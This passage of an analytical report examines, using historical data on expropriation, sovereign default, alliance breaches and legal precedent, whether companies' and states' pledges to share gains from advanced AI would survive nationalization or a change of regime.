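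Kennedy used this unit, carried the series to 1985 and reports 598 acts. The number began to rise by the mid-1960s, peaked in the 1970s and fell sharply after 1980. Minor (1994) extended the count to 1992 and found that the decline had continued, as Kobrin had expected. By one count there were only three expropriations between 1984 and 1992. Chris Hajzler covered 1993 to 2006 and found that expropriations had become more common again since the mid-1990s, though still less common than in the 1970s. Mining and oil companies were the most exposed.

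The fall in nationalizations after 1980 does not prove that governments had become more faithful to their promises. Kobrin attributed it partly to governments' growing skill at regulating foreign companies, fading memories of colonial rule and a greater need for foreign capital. There was also much less left to take, because governments had nationalized nearly all of the most sensitive industries, such as mining and oil, by 1976.

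In the early 1990s, when many developing countries were selling state companies, Kennedy warned that expropriation could return if foreigners regained control of oil, banking and telephones while people were suffering under heavy debts. Minor replied that most of the buyers were domestic and that governments had learned how badly they ran companies. Hajzler's later figures show that expropriation did increase, as Kennedy had warned, but only on the small scale that Minor's argument suggested.

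### Does a change of regime lead to expropriation?

A few governments carried out most of the expropriations. The 28 that Kennedy classes as mass expropriators were responsible for 374 of the 598 acts, or about 13 each, while the other regimes averaged less than one. Kennedy argues that leaders who seize power from a discredited government often regard everything it signed as illegitimate, including its contracts with foreign companies.

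Taking power by force did not by itself lead to mass expropriation, however. In Kennedy's case studies, the regimes that did both were led by committed nationalists, had the army's support and faced no major foreign threat. They also governed countries where foreigners were unusually dominant, because of recent colonial rule, foreign ownership of key resources or a deposed monarch's close ties to the West. Seven other mass expropriators won power through elections or popular independence movements. The remaining two, in Morocco and in Trinidad and Tobago, acted under pressure from radicals at home. Kennedy mostly studied governments that had already expropriated, so these conditions may be less useful for predicting new cases than for explaining old ones.

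Minor tested a related idea, that political violence leads to expropriation, and found almost no evidence for it. A 1980 study by David Jodice had compared 50 developing countries. Jodice measured the share of foreign investment in natural resources that each government took between 1968 and 1976, and the change in "internal war", an index of armed attacks, political assassinations and deaths from domestic violence. He found that internal war was one of the strongest influences on expropriation. In *Reassessing the link between political stability and expropriation propensity*, Minor repeated the analysis with the published data, since Jodice had used preliminary figures. This time, internal war explained at most 6.5 percent of the variation between countries, and no more than 2 percent in most versions.

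In 35 of the 50 countries, internal war had declined since the previous decade, so most governments expropriated during a calmer period. Minor thinks economic trouble, especially unstable export earnings, causes both unrest and expropriation.

These results conflict less than they seem to, because Minor measured how violent a country was and Kennedy looked at how its rulers had come to power. A coup can replace a government with few deaths, and an insurgency can kill thousands without changing who governs. Minor's results therefore do not rule out an effect of regime change, but they do count against the common assumption that unstable countries are the ones that expropriate.

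Governments also expropriate without any change of regime. In August 1969, Kenneth Kaunda, who had led Zambia since independence in 1964, "invited" foreign copper companies to sell the state 51 percent of their shares. Company officials had discussed a hypothetical takeover of this kind at the Zambian Economics Club the previous December.

Guriev, Kolotilin and Sonin (2011) studied oil nationalizations around the world from 1960 to 2006 in *Determinants of Nationalization in the Oil Sector*. They found that governments were more likely to nationalize when oil prices were high and political institutions were weak.

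In their model, high oil prices can lead a government to nationalize even though nationalization is inefficient. Suppose a foreign company runs an oilfield, and the government would lose 50 through worse management and lower investment if it took over. If oil is cheap and the company expects profits of 30, the government would lose 20 by taking the field. If oil becomes expensive and expected profits rise to 120, it would gain 70. The government may therefore break a contract that both sides were content with when oil was cheap. As an article on VoxEU puts it, high oil prices are less good for global oil companies than they may seem.

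### Default and expropriation compared

Tomz and Wright (2008), in *Sovereign Theft*, compiled a record of defaults and expropriations from 1929 to 2004. They counted a default when a national government missed a payment to private lenders beyond the grace period, or made its lenders accept worse terms. Their definition of expropriation includes nationalization, coerced sales, taking control without claiming ownership, and forcing an investor to accept major contract changes. An expropriation counts whether or not the government paid compensation.

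They sorted countries by whether each country had ever done either. The table counts the countries on their list, including some that no longer exist, such as Yugoslavia and the Soviet Union.

| | Never expropriated | Expropriated | Share that expropriated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never defaulted | 53 | 14 | 21% |
| Defaulted | 35 | 60 | 63% |

Countries that had defaulted were three times as likely to have expropriated as countries that had not defaulted. Tomz and Wright calculate that a relationship this strong would arise by chance less than once in a thousand samples. Part of the relationship may reflect the age of the countries, since the 53 that had neither defaulted nor expropriated include Estonia, Slovakia, Kyrgyzstan and other states that had existed for little more than a decade by 2004.

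The same countries tended to default on loans and expropriate foreign property, but usually at different times. Defaults were most common in the 1930s and 1980s, and expropriations in the 1970s. One explanation is that governments are most tempted to default when they are short of money, because loan payments don't fall in bad years, but gain most from expropriation in a boom, when foreign owners' profits are high. This does not explain everything, because the wave of expropriations began before commodity prices soared.

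The timing also suggests that breaking one promise does not ruin a government's relations with everyone else. If investors of every kind punished any breach, a government that had decided to expropriate would have little reason to keep paying its bonds, and the two kinds of breach would tend to happen at the same time. Tomz and Wright give another possible reason for the pattern, which is that foreign investment shifted from companies to loans during the 1970s, so governments in the 1980s had more debt to default on.

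If penalties are this narrow, a government could break an AI sharing pledge and still borrow on normal terms. The pledge would also resemble a foreign owner's stake more than a loan, since it promises a share of profits rather than a fixed sum, and the government would be most tempted to break it when times were good.

### Repudiation is rare

Tomz and Wright count a government as in default whether it reschedules a loan or denies owing it. Outright repudiation is much rarer. Oosterlinck notes that only a few countries had repudiated foreign debts before 1917, because governments feared commercial retaliation.

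One of those countries was Portugal. In 1834, after a civil war between two branches of the royal family, the victorious government of Queen Maria repudiated bonds that her defeated rival, Dom Miguel, had sold in Paris. The price of a bond with a par value of 1,000 francs fell from about 400 francs to 120 by September 1837. The Paris exchange stayed open to new Portuguese loans, but bondholders organized a boycott that made the loans hard to sell. By 1890 the boycott had brought Portugal back to negotiations, and the two sides reached an agreement in 1891.

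In most other cases, creditors got something much sooner. Josefin Meyer, Carmen Reinhart and Christoph Trebesch compiled data on more than 300 foreign debt restructurings since 1815. They found that full repudiation was rare and that the median haircut was below 50 percent.

A creditor needs to know the likely loss as well as the chance of a breach. If a new government has a 20 percent chance of breaking its promise, and creditors would then lose half of what it owes them, the expected loss is 10 percent of the debt. The beneficiaries of an AI sharing pledge could not assume that they would lose only half after a breach, because they would have no new loans to offer in return for a settlement.

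It is hard to say how much a change of government raises the risk of default. Default can bring down a government, so the two would tend to occur together even if new leaders were as willing to pay as old ones. Tomz and Wright point out that defaults are more common in bad economic times, but that the connection is weaker than researchers once assumed. Politics may therefore explain some defaults.

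Theory does not settle the question. Leaders who expect to lose office soon care less about future credit, but Tomz and Wright describe an argument by the economist Manuel Amador that such leaders still have a reason to pay. In principle, a government could stop paying, invest the money abroad, and draw on it in bad years, so that it had little need to borrow. Leaders who may soon lose office are unlikely to build up such savings, because their rivals might get to spend them, so they continue to depend on foreign credit.

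### Alliances after a change of leader

The best evidence on treaties comes from military alliances, because researchers have recorded when they began, when they were supposed to end and whether the partners kept them. *Interests, Institutions, and the Reliability of International Commitments* (Leeds, Mattes and Vogel, 2009) uses alliances between two states from 1919 to 2001 to test whether a state was more likely to end an alliance early after a leader with different supporters came to power.

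In countries that were not democracies, a change in the leader's supporters was associated with ending alliances early. In democracies, it had no effect on the chance of an early end. Leeds and colleagues conclude that democratic institutions moderate the effect of such a change, although frequent elections might seem to make democracies less reliable partners.

QoG's *Number of SOLS changes in the year*, a page in a Swedish database on the quality of government, defines the event in these studies as a change in the groups whose support allows a leader to keep power. A general's handover to a chosen deputy in the same party would not count. A president's victory in an ordinary election with the votes of different social groups could count, even if the constitution stayed the same. The measure is therefore broader than regime change in some ways and narrower in others.

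The underlying data cover 2,412 leaders in 169 countries between 1919 and 2008, according to Rice University's *New data provides insight into foreign-policy changes during leadership transition* (2016). That works out to a new leader in about 15 percent of countries each year, even if all 169 had existed for the whole 90 years. Most of those changes were too routine to threaten a treaty.

Ending an alliance early is also different from failing to help an ally in a war. Earlier research by Leeds and others found that states violated about a quarter of the alliances tested by war. *Alliance Reliability in Times of War* (Leeds 2003) found that changes in a state's power or in how it made policy strongly predicted these violations. Major powers and non-democracies were more likely to violate their treaties, which Leeds attributes to the milder consequences they face for doing so.

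The finding about major powers matters for AI because the states most likely to control advanced AI are major powers. But both sides of an alliance get something they want, such as protection, and a new government may keep the alliance for that reason alone. It would not get the same benefit from keeping a promise to give money away.

### What the counts miss

Revolutions are rare, so a few cases can change the results. The 19 violent regimes in Kennedy's study are also not independent cases, because governments copied each other, especially in oil. Once one government had nationalized an industry and survived, its neighbours felt encouraged or pressed to do the same. Such a wave can make regime change look more dangerous than it would be in another decade.

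The lists also leave out some of the best-known cases. Kennedy's 28 mass expropriators do not include Fidel Castro's government, which took over American companies in Cuba in 1960. Tomz and Wright, who describe their database as preliminary, list China, Poland and Czechoslovakia among the countries that never expropriated foreign investment after 1929, although new governments in all three nationalized foreign companies in the decade after the Second World War. They put Nigeria in the same group, but Kennedy counts Yakubu Gowon's military government there as a mass expropriator. The series also end too early to include most of Hugo Chávez's expropriations in Venezuela. Several of the omitted expropriations followed a revolution or a coup, so the data probably understate the effect of regime change.

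Researchers have to decide whether a partial breach counts as a broken promise. Tomz and Wright's definition of expropriation includes both forcing an oil company to renegotiate its contract and taking everything without paying. Some analysts of Morocco, by contrast, argued that no real expropriation had happened there because the former owners kept effective control of their businesses.

The hardest problem in measuring how often promises are broken is that people avoid relying on promises they expect a government to break. Banks do not lend to a government they think will refuse to pay, and oil companies avoid such governments or demand their money back quickly. The promises researchers can count are therefore mostly ones that looked safe enough to rely on.

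Tomz and Wright's models show how strong this effect could be. In one, a country can raise money from both lenders and direct investors, and faces a substantial separate penalty for cheating either. It keeps each kind of investment small enough that cheating is hardly ever worthwhile. Only the governments most averse to risk ever cheat, and they do so no more than 4 percent of the time. These governments would look trustworthy from their record alone, even though nobody had trusted them with more than they would willingly repay.

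The same paper derives how large a promise can be before a government prefers to break it. Suppose that output is Y, that the government keeps c and pays out the rest, and that honouring the promise brings it a benefit P, such as continued access to credit. If it values each proportional gain in wealth equally, it keeps its word as long as

ln(c) + P ≥ ln(Y), which means c ≥ e^(−P) × Y.

The largest share the government will pay is therefore 1 − e^(−P). If keeping the promise is worth about as much to it as a 10 percent rise in wealth (P = 0.1), it will pay at most 9.5 percent of its output. It will share half only if keeping the promise is worth at least as much as doubling its wealth (P ≥ 0.69). So a record of keeping small promises is weak evidence that a government would keep a promise to share half the gains of advanced AI.

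### The odds over thirty years

Even a small yearly risk adds up over a long promise. Let p be the chance that the regime changes in a given year, and q the chance that a new regime breaks the promise. The yearly chance of a breach is then p × q, and the chance of at least one breach in 30 years is

1 − (1 − pq)^30.

With p at 3 percent and q at 25 percent, the yearly chance of a breach is 0.75 percent. The promise therefore has a 99.25 percent chance of surviving each year and about an 80 percent chance of surviving all 30. The chance of a breach within 30 years is about 20 percent. The table shows how the result changes with other inputs.

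| Yearly chance of regime change (p) | Breach if q is 10% | Breach if q is 25% | Breach if q is 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (assumed) | 3% | 7% | 14% |
| 3% (assumed) | 9% | 20% | 36% |
| 11% (rough estimate) | 28% | 57% | 82% |

Two of the inputs have some basis in data, and the others are assumptions. Kennedy's 79 countries had at least 300 regimes over 26 years, which implies about 221 changes of regime in 2,054 country-years, or 11 percent a year. The true rate was probably higher, because some of the countries became independent only after 1960. The 10 percent chance of a breach is close to the 9 percent of Kennedy's regimes that became mass expropriators.

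Both p and q also have to describe the same kind of event. Kennedy's 11 percent includes ordinary changes of government, most of which did not lead to mass expropriation, so it belongs with a low q. Counting only revolutions calls for a high q but a much lower p. For a single country, the most sensible combinations are therefore a p of 11 percent with a q of 10 percent, which gives a 28 percent chance of a breach, and a p of 1 percent with a q of 50 percent, which gives 14 percent. The 82 percent figure would apply to a country with frequent upheavals, each as dangerous to old promises as a revolution.

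The formula leaves out governments that break their own promises, as Kaunda's did. If a sitting government had a 0.5 percent chance of doing so each year, the 20 percent in the worked example would rise to 31 percent.

The calculation also assumes that each new regime decides afresh, with the same odds of breaking a promise. Some promises are probably much more likely to survive than others. Suppose that half of all promises survive every change of regime and the other half fail at the first change. The average chance of a breach at the first change is still 50 percent. But with regime change at 11 percent a year, the chance of a breach within 30 years is about 48 percent instead of 82 percent. The risk that an AI sharing pledge would be broken therefore depends heavily on which kind of promise it is.

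## A company's AI sharing pledge if the state takes control

A company's AI sharing pledge may still bind it after a state takeover, but the pledge achieves little if the profits now go elsewhere. The Windfall Clause, the profit-sharing pledge that GovAI proposed in 2020, is detailed enough to show how that could happen.

### How the Windfall Clause works

A company that signs the clause owes nothing until its yearly profits before tax pass a set share of gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year. GovAI used these rates as an illustration:

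| Part of the company's yearly profit, as a share of gross world product | Share the company gives away |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

With world output at roughly $120 trillion, the 1 percent rate would start at profits of about $120 billion, and the 20 percent rate at about $1.2 trillion. When GovAI wrote, it could find no company that had ever reached the 20 percent rate. In its example, a company makes a profit of $5 trillion in 2060, when world output is $268 trillion. The company gives away $488 billion of that, a little under 10 percent.

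The pledge would cost a company far less to sign than to honor. GovAI assumed a 1 percent chance that a company would earn such profits every year from 2060, and discounted the payments at 10 percent a year. On those assumptions, the pledge would cost the company about $649 million in present value when it signed. If the profits arrived, the company would owe about 750 times that sum every year and would have a much stronger reason to try to get out of the pledge.

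The money would go to a distributor, a body that signs the contract with the company and spends the money for the general good. The people who benefit would not be parties to the contract.

GovAI's definition of a firm includes nations and universities, but its report concentrates on private companies because they led AI development and their directors' duties to shareholders raised the hardest legal questions. The report treats a state takeover mainly as a risk the clause might reduce, because other countries would object to losing their share of the profits. But it also acknowledges that signing could make a company a target for nationalization if politicians took the signature as a sign of huge future profits.

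No major AI company appears to have signed the clause. OpenAI adopted something similar in 2019, when it capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their investment and promised the rest to its nonprofit parent. It abolished the cap in October 2025. The nonprofit instead received about 26 percent of the shares and the right to more if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years.

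AI companies have since proposed that governments share the gains. The *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, a 2026 U.S. Senate bill by Bernie Sanders, quotes OpenAI's proposal for a "Public Wealth Fund" and a similar one from Anthropic, the maker of the AI model Claude. Both proposals are suggestions for public policy and don't commit either company to pay anything.

### Why a court might not enforce the pledge

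GovAI argues that the clause would be binding in the United States. If the distributor took on duties in return, such as setting up aid programmes, the clause would be an ordinary contract. American courts also enforce many promises to charities that gave nothing in return, though some states require the charity to have acted on the promise. Early payments at the 1 percent rate would help show that the company meant to be bound.

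Even if the pledge is binding, a court may have no adequate remedy for a breach. Suppose a company is close to a breakthrough and breaches the pledge by selling its technology to a buyer that has not signed it. Under English law, the distributor could normally claim damages for what it had lost, but it would have lost only a chance of future payments. It would have to prove that the chance was real, probably with technical evidence that the company controls. A judge who thought the windfall was speculative would award nothing for it.

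The distributor could instead ask for specific performance, a court order to do what the contract requires. English courts usually refuse if money would be an adequate remedy, if the promise was a pure gift, or if the company would have to break a contract with an innocent buyer.

A company might find it cheaper to break the pledge. Suppose keeping it would cost $100 billion in today's money. If the company breaks it, there is a 60 percent chance that a court awards nothing and a 40 percent chance that it awards half that amount. The expected cost of the breach is then $20 billion plus legal fees.

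GovAI proposes counting the price of such a sale as profit. If the technology is worth $1 trillion, the company has no reason to accept less, and the distributor receives its share of the price. Drafters could also have independent experts value the distributor's losses, or require the company to hand over shares instead of cash. English courts are more willing to order a transfer of shares when the shares can't be bought elsewhere. A clause that fixed enormous damages in advance would be riskier, because a court might strike it out as a penalty.

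These solutions assume that the company chooses to sell and can hold out for a full price. It has no such choice when the state takes its technology by law.

### How close governments are to taking control

In soft nationalization, the state gains increasing control over a company that stays privately owned. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, a mid-2026 analysis, concludes that soft nationalization is already under way in the United States and that full nationalization is an option only in a crisis.

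In early 2026 the Pentagon clashed with Anthropic over military use of Claude. Anthropic already supplied Claude for classified work but refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon objected to a supplier setting such limits. The Cairo Review predicts that governments will push harder against these limits as their armed forces come to depend on the models.

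President Donald Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, was milder. It opens by rejecting "overly burdensome regulation". According to the law firm Taft's summary, *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, developers may choose to give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before releasing them to trusted partners. The order expressly does not authorize a compulsory licence.

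The government has also gone beyond voluntary arrangements. It ordered a temporary restriction on access to Fable 5, a public version of one of Anthropic's most powerful models, because it believed users could get around the safeguards. Anthropic thought the problem was too limited to justify the restriction. The Cairo Review points out that nobody had settled who had the authority to decide.

Politicians who agree on little else support public ownership. On 5 June Trump told reporters that a partnership with the AI companies "would be a beautiful thing", as Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie it might be time*. A month later Moon (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government a stake*, relayed a Financial Times report that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had raised the idea of leading AI companies giving 5 percent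 of their shares to American sovereign funds.

Sanders's bill would go much further. Companies with more than $200 million a year in AI sales would pay a one-time tax in newly issued shares, giving the government half of each company. A seven-member commission would vote those shares and choose as many directors as the shares allowed. According to the Office of Senator Sanders' *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, the commission would use its votes to block decisions that hurt Americans.

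The fund could pay out up to 5 percent of its value a year, or $350 billion if it held $7 trillion. The money would go to people in the United States, whereas GovAI assumed that a windfall should benefit the whole world. *Sovereign Wealth Fund Tax on AI Companies Unveiled by Sanders* (Mollenkamp, 2026) describes the bill as unlikely to become law while Republicans were in power. A draft bill by Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Republican, mentions "potential nationalization or other strategic measures" for artificial superintelligence. The Cairo Review reads this as early contingency planning.

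In China the state already steers private AI companies through licences, security reviews, government contracts and access to computing power. According to the Cairo Review, this makes formal nationalization less likely, because Beijing can get most of what it wants without owning the companies. A takeover might also drive away the researchers who make the companies valuable. A Chinese company could therefore keep its owners and its pledge but lose much of its freedom to decide what to charge and whom to serve.

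### What American law allows

The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president require companies to put orders for national defence ahead of their other work. President Joe Biden used it in 2023 to make developers of powerful AI models report their safety tests. The act does not let a president take over a company. It originally let the president requisition property, but that power lapsed in 1953. The Supreme Court ruled in 1952 that President Harry Truman could not seize the country's steel mills without authority from Congress.

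The act is also a poor way to obtain AI cheaply, because its regulations let suppliers insist on their usual prices. To buy at cost, the government would probably need a new law or the company's agreement. The act also protects a company from damages if obeying a defence order makes it break another contract. If a company had promised poor countries computing power instead of money, the government could claim that capacity first and leave those countries without a remedy against the company.

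Buying shares is legally simpler. In August 2025 the government acquired about 10 percent of the chipmaker Intel, mostly by converting grants into shares. Owning shares doesn't give a government the power to cancel a company's contracts, but the government can still influence how much profit the company makes. Under Sanders's bill, government-appointed directors could put worker welfare, public safety and other public goals ahead of the company's financial interests. They might choose lower prices or higher wages, and either could push profits below the level at which a pledge starts to pay.

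The government can also take private property outright for public use, but the Takings Clause of the Fifth Amendment requires it to pay "just compensation", normally the property's market value. Courts try to ignore any fall in value caused by the planned taking, so American owners should be better protected than Mexican Eagle's owners were.

It is less clear whether an AI model counts as property under the clause. Musser (2026) explains in *AI Regulation and the Looming Problem of the Takings Clause* that model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, come from a mathematical process and lack the human author that copyright requires. Companies therefore protect them mainly as trade secrets. The Supreme Court ruled in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) that trade secrets can be property under the Takings Clause, but there have been few cases since.

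If the government copied a model's weights, kept them secret and let the company keep using its own copy, the company would still have a valuable secret and could not easily argue that it had lost everything. A court would probably look at how much value the company had lost, what its investors had reasonably expected, and how closely the government's action resembled an ordinary seizure. Musser also notes that the government sometimes owes nothing for property it takes in an emergency. A government that nationalized an AI company in a crisis would probably argue that this rule applied.

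### Would the beneficiaries have a claim?

If the state took over the company, shareholders would have a reasonable case for compensation, but the pledge's beneficiaries probably would not. In Omnia Commercial Co. v. United States (1923), the Supreme Court denied compensation to a buyer who lost the benefit of a steel contract when the government requisitioned the steelmaker's output.

In *Omnia Commercial Co. v. United States* (1923), Omnia had a contract to buy steel plate below the market price. During the First World War the government requisitioned the steelmaker's entire output for 1918 and told it not to fill the order. Omnia lost its expected profit and sued. The court wrote that "frustration and appropriation are essentially different things" and denied compensation because the government had taken the steel but not Omnia's contract, which had merely become impossible to perform.

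The distributor of an AI pledge would be in much the same position if the state took the company's models and data centres. The contract would still exist, but there would be no windfall profits to share. The distributor's case might look even weaker than Omnia's, because the distributor would be claiming a share of profits that might never have come. The intended recipients would have even less standing, because they had not signed the contract.

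The distributor would have a better claim if it held a right over particular assets. In *Armstrong v. United States* (1960), suppliers had liens on the hulls of boats being built for the navy. The builder defaulted and the government took the hulls, which made the liens impossible to enforce. The Supreme Court ruled that the government owed the suppliers compensation for the value of their liens. An AI company could similarly give its distributor a mortgage over data centres. Lenders would probably object, because they usually want that security for themselves.

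The distributor would also have a stronger case if the government took the pledge itself, for example by ordering the company to pay the distributor's share to the Treasury. In 1917 the United States requisitioned two ships under construction in New York, along with a Russian company's contracts for them. The Supreme Court held in *Russian Volunteer Fleet v. United States* (1931) that the company could claim just compensation, although it was foreign and the United States did not recognize the Soviet government. Being foreign would therefore not defeat a distributor's claim, but the distributor would still have to show that the government had taken something it owned.

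### What investment treaties add

Foreign shareholders may have a second route to compensation through investment treaties. In these treaties, states promise not to expropriate each other's investors without paying, and usually let investors take disputes to international arbitrators. The United States has no such treaty with China, Japan, Britain, Germany or France, so many of the largest foreign investors in American AI companies could not use this route.

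A dispute over Indian satellites shows how a security argument can reduce the compensation a tribunal awards. In 2005 Devas, an Indian company with foreign shareholders, agreed to lease satellite capacity from the commercial arm of India's space agency for broadband and multimedia services it planned to sell. The government cancelled the deal in 2011, saying it needed the radio spectrum for defence and other public purposes. Devas's Mauritian shareholders brought a claim, *CC/Devas v. India*, under a treaty between India and Mauritius that exempted measures to protect essential security interests.

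In 2016 most of the arbitrators accepted the security defence for 60 percent of the spectrum, the share they attributed to military needs. India had expropriated the other 40 percent, and in 2020 the tribunal awarded the shareholders $111 million plus interest. Deutsche Telekom, another shareholder, won a separate case under India's treaty with Germany. That treaty exempted only measures "necessary" for security, and the arbitrators decided the cancellation did not qualify. The investors have since spent years trying to collect the money.

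A government could make a much stronger security case for taking an advanced AI company than India could for taking broadband spectrum. If arbitrators followed the first Devas ruling and attributed 90 percent of the company's value to military needs, foreign shareholders would receive compensation for only a tenth of their loss.

The beneficiaries of a pledge would probably get nothing under an investment treaty. Arbitrators often require an investor to have put in money or other resources and taken a risk, and people who were promised a gift have done neither.

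### One pledge and three kinds of takeover

Suppose a company has promised to give away 10 percent of any yearly profit above $100 billion. It has invested $500 billion in models and data centres, and its technology will eventually earn $300 billion a year in profit. Without a takeover, it will then owe 10 percent of $200 billion, or $20 billion a year. This example leaves out taxes.

If the state buys half the shares, the same company still earns the profits and owes the $20 billion. It pays this before its shareholders get anything, which leaves $140 billion each for the state and the private shareholders. The pledge is safe unless the state uses its votes to reduce profits. For example, if the company cut its prices until its profits fell to $150 billion, the payment would fall to $5 billion.

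Now suppose the state instead takes the models and data centres before the large profits arrive. Investors are unsure whether the technology will succeed, so its market value is only $800 billion, and the state pays the company that amount. A new state company later earns the $300 billion a year, but it never signed the pledge. The old company invests its compensation at 5 percent and earns $40 billion a year, which is below the threshold, so it owes nothing.

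GovAI's rule on sales would help a little. The old company received $300 billion more than it had invested. If the pledge counts that gain as profit, the company owes the distributor 10 percent of the part above $100 billion. That is a one-time payment of $20 billion, equivalent to the payment from one good year. If the pledge covers only profits from selling AI, the distributor gets nothing.

In the third case, the company keeps its property, but a new law orders it to sell all its output to the state at cost. American courts generally require regulated prices to allow owners a fair return, so suppose the law also allows a profit of 10 percent a year on the $500 billion invested. The company earns $50 billion a year, half the threshold, and again owes nothing. The state saves the other $250 billion a year through lower prices.

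| What the state does | Company's yearly profit | Yearly payment under the pledge | What the state gains each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $300 billion | $20 billion | Nothing |
| Buys half the shares | $300 billion | $20 billion | $140 billion in profits |
| Takes the assets for $800 billion | $40 billion | None, after at most one payment of $20 billion | $300 billion in profits |
| Orders output at cost plus a fair return | $50 billion | None | $250 billion in lower prices |

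Nobody has broken the pledge in the last two cases. The company would still pay if its profits passed the threshold, and the state never promised anything. The distributor might have a legal claim if the managers had invited the takeover to escape the pledge, since many legal systems require the parties to a contract to act in good faith. It would have no claim against managers who simply obeyed the law.

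The company could give the distributor shares at the start instead of promising it cash later, an option GovAI also considers. With profits of $300 billion a year, a 7 percent stake would earn about $21 billion, nearly the same as the pledge. If the state took the assets, the distributor would be entitled to 7 percent of the compensation, or $56 billion. If the state ordered output at cost, the distributor's share of the profits would fall to $3.5 billion a year. OpenAI's nonprofit already holds this kind of claim. However, the company would have to give up the shares while the windfall is still only a possibility, whereas promising cash later costs it almost nothing up front.

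## A state's AI sharing pledge under a new regime

As of early December 2026, no government appears to have promised other countries a share of its future gains from advanced AI. Governments have offered training and technology, signed statements of principle and discussed larger schemes. If a government makes such a pledge, how freely its successors can drop it will depend partly on the pledge's legal form and partly on whether they still need anything from abroad.

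### What governments have offered so far

*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Clare, Manning and Dennis) distinguishes three things countries could share: resources, access to AI, and profits. Governments have so far offered only resources and access.

China's offers are the most specific. In *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony* (2026), Xi promised developing countries 5,000 places on AI training programmes over five years, AI centres with six international groupings, and an AI weather-warning system for 30 countries. The training places average about eight a year for each of roughly 130 developing countries.

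The day before that speech, 29 countries signed a treaty to found the World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai. Stan's *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (2026) names Russia, Brazil, Cuba and Venezuela among the founders. At least five more countries, including Iran and Vietnam, signed on 31 July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, lists "shared benefits" among the organization's principles but mentions no duty to hand over money, computing power or models.

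Other governments have mostly signed statements. The Embassy of India, Belgrade's *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026) lists 87 countries, including the United States and China, that endorsed the idea that humanity should share AI's benefits. Nearly all its initiatives are explicitly voluntary. In November nine governments and nine companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026). The United States and China did not sign it. The signatories want AI to be "widely available to all", but their commitments concern safety testing, accountability and incident reports.

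The American government is wary of going further. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the UN Security Council in September that international dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). The AI dividend that American officials have explored would go to the public at home (Chen, *US officials explore an AI dividend for American households*, 2026).

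The larger international schemes are still proposals. UN Secretary-General António Guterres has called for a Global Fund on AI with a $3 billion target, according to the United Nations. That is less than 1 percent of the $488 billion a year that a single company would give away in GovAI's example of the Windfall Clause. The South Centre, an organization of developing countries, argued for compulsory technology transfer in its *SC Statement to 1st Global Dialogue on AI Governance July 2026* (2026).

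### What would bind the next government

A state could make a sharing pledge through a treaty, a legally binding declaration of its own, or a political commitment with no legal force.

| | Treaty | Binding declaration | Political commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it bind a later government? | Yes, under the continuity rule | Yes, under the same rule | No |
| How can the state lawfully leave? | Under the treaty's exit clause or with the other parties' consent | Only for good reason, unless the declaration allows more | At any time |
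| Who can complain in law? | The other parties, and sometimes states the treaty was meant to benefit | States to which it made the promise | Nobody |

Hungary tested the continuity rule for treaties after its communist government fell. In 1977 it had agreed with Czechoslovakia to build dams on the Danube, and in 1992 it ended the treaty, arguing in part that politics had changed profoundly. The International Court of Justice rejected that argument in 1997, holding that the political changes were not closely enough connected with the treaty's purpose. Hungary still never built its main dam, so Slovakia, which had inherited the treaty, did not get the project despite the ruling.

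The people a pledge is meant to help would usually not be parties to the treaty. If the United States and China agreed to pay poor countries, those countries could claim a right under the treaty only if the two powers had intended to give them one. They would also need a court to hear the claim, and the International Court of Justice can do so only if both states have accepted its jurisdiction. Neither the United States nor China accepts it in general, so the treaty would need its own clause sending disputes to a court or arbitrators.

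### France's promise on nuclear tests

The main precedent for a binding declaration comes from two cases that Australia and New Zealand brought against France in 1973 over its atmospheric nuclear tests in the Pacific. France refused to take part in the proceedings. In 1974 its new president, Valéry Giscard d'Estaing, and his ministers announced that that summer's atmospheric tests would be the last.

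In December 1974 the International Court of Justice held, by nine votes to six, that these statements had legally bound France, so there was nothing left to decide. Under the *Nuclear Tests* judgments, a state can bind itself by a public declaration in any form if it intends to be bound and the speaker has authority to commit it. The promise is binding even if nobody accepts it or gives anything in return, which would help the beneficiaries of a gift. But the court also called for a narrow reading of statements that limit a state's freedom to act.

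Later rulings and guidance have limited the rule. In 1986 the court declined to treat a remark by Mali's president to a news agency as binding, partly because Mali could easily have made a formal agreement with its neighbour. Under principles the International Law Commission adopted in 2006, a promise binds a state only if it is clear and specific. The state may not revoke such a promise arbitrarily. Whether a revocation is arbitrary depends on the promise's terms, how far others have relied on it, and how much circumstances have changed.

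Xi's speech would meet some of these conditions, since he is a head of state, spoke in public, and gave numbers. But he probably did not intend to create a legal obligation, and a promise of "cooperation" would be too vague to enforce. A pledge would be much stronger if the state declared itself legally bound to pay 5 percent of a defined AI revenue every year.

France kept its promise under every later president, but it gave up little because it could still test underground. President François Mitterrand suspended underground tests in 1992, and Jacques Chirac ended the suspension in June 1995, a month after taking office. New Zealand returned to the court, which dismissed its request because the 1974 judgment covered only atmospheric tests. The binding promise outlasted the political one, but one country's experience is weak evidence that legal form was the reason.

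### Two American withdrawals

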